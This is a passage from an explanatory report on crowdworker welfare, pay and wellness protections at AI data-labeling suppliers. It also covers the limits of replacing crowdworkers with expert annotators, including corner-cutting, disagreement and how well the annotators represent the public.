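Anthropic makes a public commitment about its labelers' welfare in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a document about the model's training and testing. ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards* reproduces the clause from a July 2026 copy. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and are committed to safe workplaces wherever their workers live. Its contracts with the platforms include standards for crowdworkers' wellness.

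Putting the standards into contracts addresses part of the criticism of OpenAI's arrangement with Sama, because a supplier that ignores them breaks its agreement. But the card does not set out the standards, a minimum wage or any way of checking compliance. Anthropic's researchers were more specific in 2022, when they published what they paid crowdworkers. Outsiders could compare those rates with a minimum wage, but "fair and ethical" is too vague to check that way.

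Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time, provides mental health resources and an anonymous hotline, and pays at least the local minimum wage. Workers suing the company in the United States accuse it of failing to pay them and of exposing them to traumatic material without adequate protection. They say they had to talk with a chatbot about how to murder or poison someone.

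Appen, another supplier, started a wellness program for content moderators and improved how it asks for their consent after an assessment by Fairwork (2025), which gave it four points out of ten. Workers at Sama told Fairwork that wellness sessions could fall outside their paid hours, a problem similar to the one OpenAI's labelers had described. Sama then changed its policy to pay for that time. Outside pressure can evidently improve conditions, though Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 changes it promised in 2023.

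Many workers lack such protections. *Locating Risk* (2025), a study of people who design labeling tasks with harmful content, found that these designers warn crowdworkers about the risks ad hoc, with little support from the platforms. In the American survey, 70% of workers said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they didn't sign. Sixty-two percent said their employer offered no mental health support.

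### What specialists leave unsolved

Higher pay does not stop people from cutting corners. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman said that it had caught some of them using AI to rate AI output, as Futurism reported. When specialists do this, the developer pays expert rates for a chatbot's ratings.

Expertise does not eliminate disagreement either. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, even though half of the judgments came from experts. Hiring more experts per pair would help separate mistakes from differences of opinion, but at $75 an hour, that would cost much more than it did with crowdworkers.

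Specialists may also represent the public less well than the labelers they replace. The Handshake guide for Stagecraft describes its focus as "knowledge work, not manual labor", and Handshake's listing for celebrity managers is open only to people in the United States. The nineteen InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey came from at least ten countries, and none had a doctorate. A group of American professionals with graduate degrees would probably know more than those contractors but have less varied lives.

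Medical training is more useful for judging a chatbot's answer about whether two drugs interact dangerously than its answer to a patient who asks whether to continue a painful treatment. An oncologist can correct a false survival rate in the second answer, but can't tell from medical training alone how much the answer should encourage the patient to hope, or whether it should mention the cost to the family.
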